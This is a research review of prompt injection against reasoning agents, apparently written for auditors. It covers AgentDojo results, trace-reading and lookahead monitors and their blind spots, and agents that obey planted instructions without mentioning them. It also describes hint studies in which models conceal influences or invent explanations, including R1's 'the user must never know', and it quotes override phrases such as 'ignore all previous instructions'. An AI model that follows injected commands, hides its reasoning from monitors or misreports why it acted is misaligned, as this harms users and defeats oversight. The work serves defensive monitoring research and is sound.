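For Qwen3-8B, the read-time share fell by 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.38). It fell in every suite, most in travel, from 0.90 to 0.35. Under AgentDojo's official label, the overall share fell from 0.89 to 0.57. Qwen recommends different sampling settings for its two modes, which might have explained the drop, but the share barely changed when Jia and colleagues ran the non-thinking mode with the thinking settings.

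The evidence is weaker for Gemini. The drop from 0.52 to 0.39 is not statistically significant on either label. Gemini complied 98% of the time on the Slack tasks with thinking on, which left too little variation to divide meaningfully.

Thinking also changed which situations were dangerous. Across the banking states, Qwen3-8B's probabilities of compliance with thinking on and off had a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.98 when only the sampling settings changed. A developer who finds the riskiest tasks with thinking off therefore cannot assume that the same tasks will be riskiest with it on.

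The effect of thinking also depended on the attack's wording. With AgentDojo's default attack, which presents the planted instruction as a message from the user, thinking lowered the banking share by 0.25. With an attack that openly told the agent to ignore all previous instructions, the drop was only 0.06 and not significant under the researchers' label, but 0.18 and significant under the official one. The agent reasoned for about as long in both cases, with medians of 1,145 and 1,202 tokens, so trace length does not explain the difference.

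Jia and colleagues suggest that the default attack gives the agent more to reason about than an open override does, because it leaves the agent with two conflicting requests that both seem to come from the user. They did not test this explanation directly.

### Whether the context gives any warning

Earlier test setups had suggested that a monitor could detect a hijack partway through the context, before the agent acted. Jia and colleagues found that this result depended on where the setup put the descriptions of the agent's tools. Normally these descriptions are in the system prompt, and the newest tool output is near the end of the context. With this layout, the context gave no advance warning in the banking tasks. The injection ended 96% of the way through, and in 29% of complying runs with thinking off, the agent acted in the same step that it read the injection.

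Moving the tool descriptions after the newest output meant that the injection ended 26% of the way through the context. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations could then identify runs in which the agent complied with the injection much earlier in the context. The change also lowered the success rate of banking attacks from 48% to 29%. This layout can therefore make an agent look easier to monitor and harder to attack than it would be in ordinary use.

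### How the decision forms during the reasoning

A low read-time share could mean that an agent deliberates or that it behaves erratically. SmolLM3 had a share of only 0.25 even with thinking off, and in one run it wrote that the injected request was unrelated to its task and then transferred money to the attacker anyway.

To find out how much the reasoning contributes, Jia and colleagues took states from which some runs complied and others did not. They cut each run's trace after 30%, 50% or 70% of its length and had the agent write four continuations from each cut. Let *q<sub>b</sub>(f)* be the share of run *b*'s continuations that comply when the researchers cut the trace at fraction *f*. The determined share is

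$$D(f) = \frac{\sum_s \text{Var}_{b \in s}[q_b(f)]}{\sum_s p_s(1-p_s)}$$

where *p<sub>s</sub>* is the state's own probability of compliance. The denominator is the variance that was still open when the agent read the injection. The numerator is the part of it that the partial trace has settled. At the start of the trace *D* is 0, because all the runs from a state are still identical. It would be 1 if every continuation from a given cut led to the same outcome. Four continuations give only a rough estimate of *q<sub>b</sub>*, so the researchers corrected both this measure and the read-time share for the extra scatter that small samples produce.

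For Qwen3-8B on the banking tasks, 0.66 of the variance was settled at read time, which left 0.34 open. After 30% of the reasoning, the partial trace determined 0.36 of what was left. The share of all the variance settled by that point was therefore

$$0.66 + 0.34 \times 0.36 = 0.78$$

It rose to 0.84 halfway through the trace and to 0.87 after 70%. The remaining 0.13 depended on what the agent wrote or did after that.

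The decision sometimes formed unevenly. For Qwen3-14B on the banking tasks, the determined share was 0.30 after 30% of the reasoning, 0.32 after 50%, and 0.66 after 70%. A monitor that checked this agent at the halfway point would have little more information about the decision than one that checked at 30%.

This is good evidence that the trace affects what the agent does. Runs from the same state share the same context, so differences between their continuations must come from the reasoning written before the cut. The trace was not just an explanation of a choice the agent had already made on reading the injection. But text can influence an outcome without showing a reader why, as the intermediate results in a calculation can.

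Since the outcome is still largely undecided early in the trace, a defence could act during the reasoning, for example by restating the user's request. Jia and colleagues proposed this but did not test it.

### Why the usual score flatters a monitor

Researchers often score a monitor by its AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that the monitor gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen complying run than to a randomly chosen resisting run, with ties counting as half. A perfect monitor scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

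A monitor can get a high AUC without using the reasoning. Suppose nine of ten runs from a risky state comply, and one of ten runs from a safe state does. A monitor that ignores the traces and scores every run from the risky state 80 and every run from the safe state 20 would still get a high AUC.

Pairing each of the 10 complying runs with each of the 10 resisting runs gives 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the complying run comes from the risky state and the resisting run from the safe one, so the monitor ranks them correctly. It ties on the 18 pairs from the same state and ranks one pair wrongly. Counting each tie as half, its pooled AUC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although it cannot distinguish between runs from the same state.

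The within-state AUC avoids this problem by comparing only runs from the same state. The monitor in the example scores exactly 0.5. The two measures are related by

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \kappa\,\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\kappa)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{between}}$$

where *κ* is the share of pairs that come from the same state, here 0.18. When most pairs come from different states, the pooled score mainly measures how well a monitor recognises risky situations. That can be useful for deciding where to apply safeguards, but it does not show whether the trace helps predict what a particular run will do.

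Even an ideal monitor cannot reach an AUC of 1 while the outcome is still open, because it can at best rank runs by their true probability of compliance given the trace so far. Jia and colleagues estimated that probability from the four continuations and used the resulting within-state AUC as a decision ceiling. Four continuations give a noisy estimate, so the measured ceiling is probably a little too low, and a monitor can occasionally score above it.

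### Monitors that read the trace and monitors that judge simulated actions

The researchers tested two kinds of language-model monitor. One received the partial trace and a description of the planted instruction, and estimated the probability that the agent would follow that instruction. The other, which they call a lookahead monitor, judged the tool calls in the four continuations. It received the user's request and the tool output containing the injection, but the researchers did not identify the planted instruction for it.

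The table gives the within-state AUC for Qwen3-8B on the banking tasks.

| Monitor | After 30% of the trace | After 50% | After 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision ceiling | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o, reading the trace | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash without thinking, reading the trace | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5, reading the trace | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reading the trace | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
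| DeepSeek-v4-flash with thinking, reading the trace | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5, judging simulated calls | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, judging simulated calls | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The two weak monitors, GPT-4o and DeepSeek without thinking, were no better than chance after 30% of the reasoning trace. They were significantly below the ceiling in all 15 comparisons across the banking and Slack tasks and both Qwen models. Before the experiments, Jia and colleagues had predicted that such monitors would reach 0.70 at that point, but the monitors reached 0.52 to 0.65 in the test of that prediction.

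The weak monitors often had the relevant evidence and misread it. In 33 banking runs, the agent complied, and so did all four continuations from the halfway point of the trace. Both weak monitors gave nine of these runs a risk score below 30 out of 100, although seven of the nine partial traces discussed the injection. Both gave the lowest possible score to one in which the agent treated the planted instruction as a note from the user and wavered over whether to redirect a scheduled payment.

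The weak DeepSeek monitor did better on the banking tasks when the researchers asked it to predict the agent's next tool call before estimating the risk. Its gap from the ceiling shrank from 0.22–0.25 to 0.08–0.11, so some of its apparently limited ability may be due to a poor prompt.

The strong monitors (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek with thinking) were significantly below the ceiling in only three of 18 comparisons. This does not show that they were close to it, because each setting covered only 32 to 39 states, and gaps as large as 0.11 on the banking tasks did not reach significance. The researchers added these monitors after seeing the weak ones fail, so the comparison was not planned in advance.

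Judging simulated calls came closer to the ceiling. With GPT-5 as judge, the lookahead monitor was at most 0.04 below it, and the gap was never significant. This is partly because the judge scored the same four continuations that the researchers had used to estimate the ceiling, so it only had to recognise which of them followed a planted instruction. GPT-4o could not do this reliably and was 0.17 to 0.38 below the ceiling, although it came within 0.06 when the researchers told it what the instruction was.

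Lookahead also takes a lot of compute. Four continuations require four runs of the agent and four calls to the judge at every checkpoint, while a monitor that reads the trace needs one call. If the continuations extend over several turns, their tool calls must run in an isolated copy of the environment so that a simulated payment doesn't move real money. Judging only the calls in the current turn avoids this, but it was significantly below the ceiling in three of nine comparisons.

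On the Slack tasks, the lookahead monitors also raised more false alarms. Some occurred when the agent forwarded an article containing the injected text. Others occurred when the agent read every channel because the user's task required it, even though this was also the attack's first step.

Checking the agent's actual tool call is simpler and more accurate. GPT-5 and Claude scored 0.97 to 1.00 when they judged calls the agent had issued. But this check gives no advance warning, because the agent is already trying to act.

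Classifiers trained on the model's internal activations did not detect the decision earlier than classifiers trained on text. Over the first 20% of the reasoning, the difference in AUC between them ranged from −0.07 to +0.03 and was never significant.

In real use, a monitor also cannot determine when a trace is 30% complete. When the researchers measured progress in tokens instead, the strong monitors reached an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 on the Slack tasks after 256 tokens. On the banking tasks, every monitor that read the trace still scored between 0.56 and 0.62 after 512 tokens. The strong monitors needed 1,024 tokens to pass 0.80 on these tasks, where the median trace was only 1,432 tokens long.

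### A password change with no sign in the trace

In some runs where the agent obeyed the injection, its trace showed almost no sign that it would. In one banking task, the injection told the agent to change the account password. By halfway through its trace, the agent had looked for last month's bill and concluded that the user's message was unclear and might be a test. It had not mentioned a password or the injected text. It then changed the password, and it also did so in all four continuations from the halfway point.

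All six variants of the trace-reading monitor scored this run near zero. The judges of simulated calls scored it as almost certain to comply, because the continuations included the password change. Only the first half of the trace is known to lack this evidence, so the agent may have mentioned the password later.

Jia and colleagues looked at runs in which the agent was already set to comply with the injection after 30% of its reasoning, but which two strong monitors had scored below 30. The partial reasoning never mentioned the injection in three of six such runs on the banking tasks and six of nine on Slack. These counts are small and cover only runs the monitors missed, so they do not show how often an agent complies without mentioning an injection.

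Conversely, an agent can discuss an injection and then refuse it. In the banking states with mixed outcomes, most complying runs and nearly half of the resisting ones discussed the injection early in the trace. An early mention shows an auditor that the agent noticed the planted text, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent will obey.

### Why one run per task is not enough

Benchmarks usually run each combination of a task and an injection once. If an agent complies from a given state with probability *p*, two runs give the same result with probability

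$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

The probability that two independent runs of the same task have the same outcome is 0.98 if the agent complies with the injection 1% of the time, but only 0.58 if it complies 70% of the time. When more of the outcome depends on the reasoning, more states have intermediate compliance rates, and a single run becomes a less reliable label for its task.

| Agent and tasks | Two runs agree, off → on | Runs needed per task, off → on |
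|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, office work | 99% → 94% | 1 → 1 |
| Qwen3-8B, banking | 95% → 83% | 1 → 3 |
| Qwen3-8B, Slack | 93% → 77% | 1 → 7 |
| Qwen3-8B, travel | 95% → 68% | 1 → 11 |
| Nemotron, banking | 95% → 65% | 1 → 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, banking and Slack | 77% → 81% | 5 → 3 |

The right-hand column gives the number of runs needed for a majority vote to have a 90% chance of matching the more likely outcome. Gemini was already inconsistent when thinking was off, so thinking is not the only cause of unreliable labels.

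Averages over a whole benchmark are much steadier because errors on individual tasks partly cancel out. The overall attack success rate had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 3.4 points across sets of runs. That is small compared with Nemotron's jump from 6% to 51%, but it can hide a modest effect. On the travel tasks, thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's attack success by 4.6 points, but it appeared to raise attack success in 14% of simulated comparisons with one run per task in each mode.

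Unreliable labels also affect the evaluation of monitors. With thinking on, up to 21% of single runs ended in the less likely outcome for their state. A monitor that correctly identified the more likely outcome would be marked wrong on those runs. Jia and colleagues therefore recommend running each task several times and scoring monitors against the rate of compliance. Their figures come from a single benchmark, so the number of runs needed may differ for other tasks and attacks.

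## What the reasoning trace says about an injection, and what it leaves out

The automated monitors that Jia and colleagues tested on AgentDojo had to predict an agent's action from part of its trace. An auditor working afterwards can read the whole trace, if the provider returned one, and compare it with what the agent did. The trace can still be hard to interpret, because a mention of a planted instruction doesn't mean the model followed it, and the model can also follow one without mentioning it.

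### Four things to look for

In the recipe example, where a web page tells AI systems to end every summary with "pineapple", an auditor can check four things.

| What to check | Where to look | What it would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Trace | The model writes that the page contains a line about "pineapple" |
| Recognition as untrusted | Trace | It writes that the line comes from the page and not from the user |
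| Stated intent | Trace | It writes that it will ignore the line, or that it will follow it |
| Action | Answer and tool calls | The summary ends with "pineapple", or it does not |

Only the action shows whether the attack worked. The other three can occur in almost any combination. A model might notice the line and mistake it for the user's request, or recognise that it comes from a stranger and add the word anyway because it seems harmless.

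If the trace is empty, the auditor should record the first three as unknown. Recording them as "no" would treat missing evidence as evidence that the model overlooked the line.

### The Sarvam-105B study

Madhusudhanan (2026), in *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish*, labelled these things separately for Sarvam-105B, a model from the Indian company Sarvam AI. The study used eight invented scenarios, four in a pilot and four in a follow-up with a plan registered in advance. Both sets covered the same four types of attack: a simple override, a false claim of authority, a replacement for the task's output and an attempt to extract a planted secret. Each scenario had versions in English, Tamil and Tanglish, a mixture of the two, which gave 12 combinations of scenario and language in each phase.

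Madhusudhanan tested the model on each combination under four conditions: a clean task, a prompt whose trusted part openly asked for the target text, and two prompts with the attack inside a block marked as untrusted content, one with thinking off and one with it on. He made one call per condition, with no retries, and counted an attack as successful only if the output exactly matched the attacker's target. The model answered all 23 available clean tasks correctly and produced the target in 23 of 24 trusted cases, so it could both do the user's tasks and produce the attacker's text.

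| Phase | Attacks that succeeded, thinking off | Attacks that succeeded, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 5 of 12 | 1 of 11 |
| Follow-up | 2 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

The study gives no reason to expect that thinking lowers the attack success rate. In the pilot, four combinations went from a successful attack to resistance when thinking was on, and none went the other way. But if each change were equally likely to go either way, all four would match one time in eight. In the follow-up, one combination improved with thinking on and two got worse.

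Its results on the traces are more useful. Madhusudhanan labelled the traces without seeing the final answers, the attackers' targets or the outcomes. Twenty of the 24 attacks with thinking on produced a trace, three produced an empty one, and one call failed.

| Outcome | Traces | Noticed | Recognised as untrusted | Intent to ignore | Intent to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to the user's task | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 0 |
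| Attack succeeded | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The model's stated intent matched the outcome in all 20 traces. The model noticed the planted text every time, so noticing did not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Whether it recognised the text as untrusted was only slightly more informative. In two of the three successful attacks, the model recognised the text as untrusted and then stated that it would follow it. An auditor who treated recognition as a sign of safety would have missed both attacks.

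A fourth attack succeeded with an empty trace, so nobody could label its intent.

The blinding was imperfect because a complete trace may contain a draft of the answer, which would reveal the outcome to the annotator. Madhusudhanan was also the only annotator and had seen two of the pilot traces before settling the labelling rules. Excluding those two did not change the pattern.

### How little three out of three proves

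An auditor would want to know how often stated intent reveals a successful attack. Three out of three is 100%, but a much less reliable signal could also produce that result by luck. The exact 95% confidence interval starts at the detection rate *d* that would give three detections in a row only 2.5% of the time:

$$d^3 = 0.025, \qquad d = \sqrt[3]{0.025} \approx 0.29$$

The data are therefore compatible with a signal that misses about 70% of successful attacks. Raising the lower limit on the detection rate above 90% would take 36 detections without a miss.

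If the empty trace counts as a miss, the detection rate is three out of four, with an interval from 19% to 99%. There were no false alarms in the 17 runs in which the model resisted, but this result is also consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. Both intervals are probably too narrow because they assume independent runs, while the study used each scenario in three languages.

### Recognising a risk without acting on it

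Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, found a similar gap between recognition and action in a larger set of runs. They first trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations, to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection. On tasks, attacks and system prompts not used in training, the best probe for each of eight open models reached an AUC of 0.93 to 0.98.

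They then examined the reasoning in 634 turns where the probe had correctly detected an injection. Most commonly, the model either never discussed the risk or recognised it but did not change what it did next. An auditor would find no discussion of the risk in the first case, and could find a reassuring sentence next to a harmful tool call in the second.

When the trace contained effective defensive reasoning, the attack failed 92.9% of the time. But across the full data, attacks failed in 76% to 99.6% of injected runs, depending on the model. So defensive reasoning is more informative for models that attacks often succeed against than for models that almost always resist.

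A classifier can find a pattern in the activations that the model does not use when choosing an action, so the probe's success does not show that a model "knew" about the attack and hid it. Dong and colleagues did show that added reasoning can change the action, by inserting a short passage of anti-injection reasoning at the start of the trace when the probe detected an injection. On a set of difficult tasks, this reduced the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. An auditor of such a system has to know which sentences the defence inserted, since these are not evidence of what the model noticed by itself.

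When an injection succeeds, the reasoning trace may contain a wrong explanation or no explanation. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) includes a successful attack in which the injection appeared as a "Click here" button. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly reasoned that the button was a way to reveal the page's content, and its trace did not mention that it was leaving its task. In another run, GPT-5 clicked on the attacker's element and the log contained no reasoning. The injection had told the agent to keep its narration brief, which may have suppressed the text an auditor would need.

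### Hints that change an answer without appearing in the trace

Researchers have more data on a related problem, in which a hint changes a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. In 2025, Anthropic researchers inserted six types of hint into such questions and checked whether the models mentioned them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that when a hint had influenced a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

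Young repeated the design with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions, asking each question with and without a hint pointing to a wrong answer. If a model switched to that answer, Young counted the case as influenced, and another model judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint. Traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 influenced cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

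| Hint pointing to a wrong answer | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question label it as the answer key | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained it through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the influential hints in Young's study, nearly twice the rate in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made them easier to mention, and the judge may have used a broader definition of acknowledgement. A single percentage cannot describe how openly a model reports its influences, because the result depends heavily on the scoring method. A second method, which combined text patterns with a panel of three model judges, gave an overall rate of 82.6% for the same cases.

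A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compared the trace with the answer segment by searching both for keywords in 10,506 cases where a model gave the hinted answer.

| Where hint-related keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

An auditor who reads only answers would miss most of these hints. The gap between trace and answer was largest for StepFun's Step-3.5-Flash, which used the keywords only in the trace in 94.7% of cases. For gpt-oss-120b the figure was 93.0%, and none of its answers contained the keywords. But the keywords included common words such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear in reasoning unrelated to the hint. Traces are also longer than answers, so they have more chances to match. The comparison is good evidence that traces contain more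 about the hints, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For example, a model might notice a suggested answer and then write out a calculation that actually determines its choice. The trace would still omit what an auditor looking for outside influence most needs to know, which is that the model noticed the suggestion.

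### Telling models to disclose

If models leave out what influenced their answers, an obvious remedy is to tell them that someone is watching or to ask them to report what they noticed. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, January 2026) tested both. The main experiment gave 11 models multiple-choice questions with hints pointing to wrong answers.

| Instruction | Responses that acknowledged the hint |
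|---|---|
| Think step by step | 20.7% |
| The same, with a notice that the reasoning is monitored and logged | 21.8% |
| The same, with a request to report any hints and say whether to follow them | 100% |

The monitoring notice made no significant difference. Stronger wording in a later experiment, including a warning that the system would flag hidden influences, raised acknowledgement from 33.2% to 39.5%.

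The explicit request worked much better, but it also produced false reports, with 68.2% of 220 responses to questions without a hint counted as acknowledging one. In another experiment with seven types of hint, the request produced acknowledgement rates of 85% to 90%, so the 100% rate may not apply elsewhere.

Mehta's method of counting may explain some of these figures. A program searched the responses for terms such as "hint" and "notice", and nobody checked its results by hand. A response containing "I notice no hints in this question" could therefore count as an acknowledgement. Models are likely to write such sentences when prompted to look for hints, which could inflate both the 100% and the 68.2%.

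The 20.7% includes responses in which the model ignored the hint, so it is also not the share of influences that models disclosed. Only 22% of responses in the main experiment gave the hinted answer. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly expanded GDP as "gross domestic product" and did not mention a tag that marked another option as verified, but the tag had not influenced its answer. Mehta also searched the models' responses and classed seven of the 11 as chat models, so the figure describes step-by-step answers at least as much as separate reasoning traces.

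Asking for disclosure may also reduce accuracy. In an experiment that compared the three instructions again, accuracy was 43.6% with the ordinary prompt and 27.7% with the explicit request. The share of responses that followed the hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. Looking for the hint may have drawn more attention to it. However, Mehta did not match the questions across conditions, so some of the difference could come from harder questions.

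### Asking afterwards

An auditor might instead ask the model what influenced it after it has answered. When Mehta did this, models confirmed seeing the hint in 99.4% of the ordinary-prompt trials. Mehta took this as evidence that the models had deliberately left it out. But the follow-up question asked specifically about hints, and a model could find the hint by rereading the original question. Its reply therefore shows little about how it produced the first answer.

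In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the explanations models give after answering, when the researchers knew what had changed the answer. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, using 50 questions for which one item almost always appeared. Then, at the start of the model's own trace, they inserted a reason to omit that item. They call this method Thought Injection. Han and colleagues had planted flawed arguments in the same place for RFEval, but Hao and colleagues also asked the model afterwards why the item was missing.

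Some of the inserted reasons were extreme, such as avoiding Einstein out of hatred for humans. Others were more plausible, such as avoiding him because pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. An explanation counted as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

| Model | Lists with the usual item: normal / extreme reason / plausible reason | Disclosure: extreme / plausible reason |
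|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% / 26.4% / 43.6% | 5.1% / 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% / 8.1% / 7.1% | 17.9% / 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% / 7.8% / 13.9% | 1.0% / 14.2% |

The inserted text strongly affected the lists, but the models usually gave a different explanation for the omission. When they left out Einstein, they often claimed to have wanted a range of scientific fields. Removing the capital letters and softening the tone of the extreme reason barely changed the disclosure rates, and replacing hatred with a wish to deceive people also had little effect.

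Hao and colleagues also tested whether models would disclose an uncontroversial reason. The inserted reason was that Newton did not belong on the list because he lived in an earlier century, and the models gave reasons of this kind in more than 95% of cases. This is a weak control, because a model could give the same reason from general knowledge without using its earlier trace.

The location of the inserted text also mattered in a case study of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers asked for the five most important American presidents and inserted an order to leave out Lincoln. When the order was in the user's message, R1 told the user it had followed their instruction. When the order was in the system prompt or the trace, R1 left out Lincoln but explained the choice with invented historical criteria. The case study tested one question on one model, so it shows only that location can affect disclosure.

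These failures occurred in the later explanation, and the trace could still be revealing. In one run, where the system prompt had told R1 that users could not see its reasoning, R1 left out Einstein and wrote in its next trace that "the user must never know" the reason. In another run, its trace described the omission as a deliberately provocative perspective, which an auditor could easily mistake for an ordinary editorial decision. An auditor should therefore read the original trace rather than rely on the model's later account of it.

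### Hints are not commands

Results about hints do not apply directly to prompt injection. A hint suggests an answer to the user's question, so a model that follows it still gives the expected kind of answer. An auditor may be unable to tell whether the model chose that answer because of the hint or its own calculation. Researchers usually identify the hint's influence by asking the same question without it.

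An injected command usually calls for an action the user's task does not require, such as a payment to another account. To make the payment, the agent has to put the account number in a tool call, where an auditor can find it even if it never appears in the trace. So a 25% disclosure rate for hints does not mean an auditor would miss 75% of injected payments.

Injected commands most resemble hints when they influence a choice the user has asked the model to make, so hint studies are a better guide to these cases than to unauthorised payments. In Wirth's recruiting test, a CV contained a hidden instruction to recommend its author, and the resulting recommendation letter looked like the output the recruiter wanted. A hotel's website could similarly contain an instruction for an AI travel agent to rank that hotel first. Such cases may involve no suspicious tool call, so an auditor depends more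 on the trace and on comparison runs without the planted text.

### When most alarms are false

Even a fairly accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if successful injections are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent run in 1,000 is compromised, and that a monitor catches 90% of those runs while wrongly flagging 1% of all others. In 100,000 runs, it would correctly flag 90 compromised runs and wrongly flag 999 others.

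| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not compromised | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 999} \approx 0.08$$

About 8% of the alarms are correct, so someone has to review 1,089 runs to find 90 attacks. Another 10 attacks raise no alarm. If one run in ten were compromised, as might happen in a benchmark full of attacks, the same monitor's alarms would be correct 91% of the time. An auditor cannot assume that a percentage measured on a benchmark will hold in ordinary use.

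The false-alarm rate matters more here than the detection rate. Raising detection from 90% to 100% would increase the share of alarms that are real only from about 8% to 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. A researcher would need 368 uncompromised runs with no false alarms to establish, with the same 95% interval, that the rate is below even 1%. The 17 resisting runs in the Sarvam study are far too few, and each contained an injection, whereas most runs in ordinary use would not.

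A second check can remove many false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would keep 81 of the 90 real alarms and about 10 of the 999 false ones. About 89% of the remaining alarms would be real, but the two checks together would miss 19 attacks instead of 10. The benefit would be smaller if both checks used the same trace, because one misleading sentence could cause errors in both, so it is better to base the second check on other records.

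### What to compare with the trace

When a banking agent pays a bill that contains a planted payment instruction, as in the AgentDojo example, the auditor needs the material the agent read, its tool calls and its answer, as well as the trace.

| Record | What to check | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Whether third-party material contains instructions | A line in the bill asks for a second transfer |
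| Tool calls | Whether each action serves the user's request | The agent pays an account unrelated to the bill |
| Answer | Whether it reports what the agent did | It mentions one payment when the agent made two |
| Trace | How the model interpreted the instruction | It treats the planted line as a note from the user |

Checking the actions before reading the trace is safer, because a plausible explanation can make an unauthorised payment look reasonable. The auditor also has to compare each action with the task. Finding an account number in third-party material does not prove an attack, because the legitimate number comes from the bill too.

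An auditor can learn from differences between the trace and the tool calls. If the agent writes in the trace that it will ignore the planted line, but the tool calls include the second transfer, the agent was compromised. If the trace never mentions the line and the agent makes only the correct payment, the attack failed, but the auditor can't tell whether the model noticed the line.

When the records are inconclusive, the auditor can run the task several times with the planted text and several times without it. This comparison is especially useful when the agent only makes a recommendation, because there is no unauthorised payment to find. MELON, one of the defences that Dong and colleagues review, automates a related test by comparing the agent's behaviour in the original run with its behaviour in a masked version.

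The trace can also help an auditor locate the source of an attack they have already detected. *AgentTracer* (2026) describes a system that combines reasoning records with tool calls to connect a harmful action to the text that caused it. Tracing was less effective without the reasoning. The system can also follow an injection that an agent stored in memory in one session and acted on in another. In an exploratory test of 45 such cases, it identified the point of injection more than 85% of the time, but it needed the earlier session's logs as well as the trace from the session where the harm occurred.

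## Why the tags are not a security boundary and what an auditor is shown

The log of an agent's run labels each piece of text, for example as system, user, tool or reasoning. The model receives all of this text as one sequence of tokens, and the tags are part of that sequence. A tool tag around a web page is evidence that the page is data, but a sentence on that page can still affect the model as a user's request would. An auditor therefore cannot assume from the labels that the model treated the text accordingly.

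Conventional software separates instructions from data more strictly. An operating system can mark a region of memory as data, which prevents the processor from running anything stored there. Language models have no such mechanism by default. Developers train them to follow system and user text and to use tool output only as information, so the boundary is only as reliable as that training.

### What role probes measure

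*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines how models internally represent the source of a text. It introduces role probes, which are linear probes that estimate from a model's activations which of five roles each token has: system, user, reasoning, assistant answer or tool output.

In ordinary conversations, tags and writing style go together, so a probe trained on them might learn only the style. The researchers instead took passages of web text that were not conversations and put each passage inside all five kinds of tag. Because the words were the same every time, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. For a token *t* with activations *h<sub>t</sub>*, its estimate that the token is reasoning is

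$$\text{CoTness}(t) = P(\text{reasoning} \mid h_t)$$

Userness and Toolness are the same estimate for the user and tool roles.

The researchers then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, changing only the tags.

| Tags in the conversation | Average CoTness of the model's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around everything | 85% |

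With user tags around everything, the reasoning text had a Userness of only 2%. A classifier trained only on the effect of tags therefore responded mainly to style. The researchers got a similar result when they put user messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags. Across four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, average Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and Toolness never exceeded 20%.

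The paper also shows that text imitating a model's own reasoning can gain trust that its source does not deserve. An auditor therefore can't assume that the think tags contain all the text the model used as reasoning, since some of it may be in a tool result.

### Whether role confusion causes the attacks to succeed

Ye and colleagues call this mismatch role confusion and argue that it causes prompt injection. In their main test with an agent, they varied only the text that introduced a planted command. Over 1,000 attempts, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the command's Userness was in the lowest range and 70% when it was in the highest. The researchers measured Userness before the model generated anything, so the model's response could not have affected it.

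The correlation is strong, but the probe might measure something that only accompanies the real cause. Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses), repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b and got results in the same direction. He then tried to change the model's behaviour by steering, which means adding a vector to its activations. Steering along the probe's reasoning direction changed the probe's reading but hardly changed attack success. Steering along a direction chosen specifically to change compliance also had little effect, so the first result is not clear evidence against the theory.

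Mogford next replaced the model's whole representation of the planted text with its representation of a reworded version. Attack success fell from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size lowered it just as much. These experiments used only 16 prompts and one model, so they could not settle the question.

One of the paper's authors replied that the probe's direction is a measurement and was never meant to be the cause, and that the causal evidence comes from varying the introduction while keeping the command fixed. That argument holds only if the introduction affects compliance solely through the role that the model perceives. An introduction could also make a command more prominent or more plausible, and the experiment does not rule this out. Later steering experiments on the same model raised and lowered attack success by moving a command's representation between tool and user,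 which supports the causal account for commands planted in tool output.

Role probes are less useful as alarms. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted them to detect injections in two newer open models and measured how well the probes separated 2,000 attacks per model from 1,000 harmless inputs. The AUC was 0.71 for Qwen3.6-35B and 0.77 for Gemma-4-26B, rising to 0.82 and 0.80 for successful attacks alone. A method that tracks how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction did better on successful attacks, at 0.95 and 0.89. Both researchers work for a security vendor. Their probe measured resemblance to system text instead of user text, so the scores don't directly test Userness as an alarm.

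### When an imitated tag looks the same in the log

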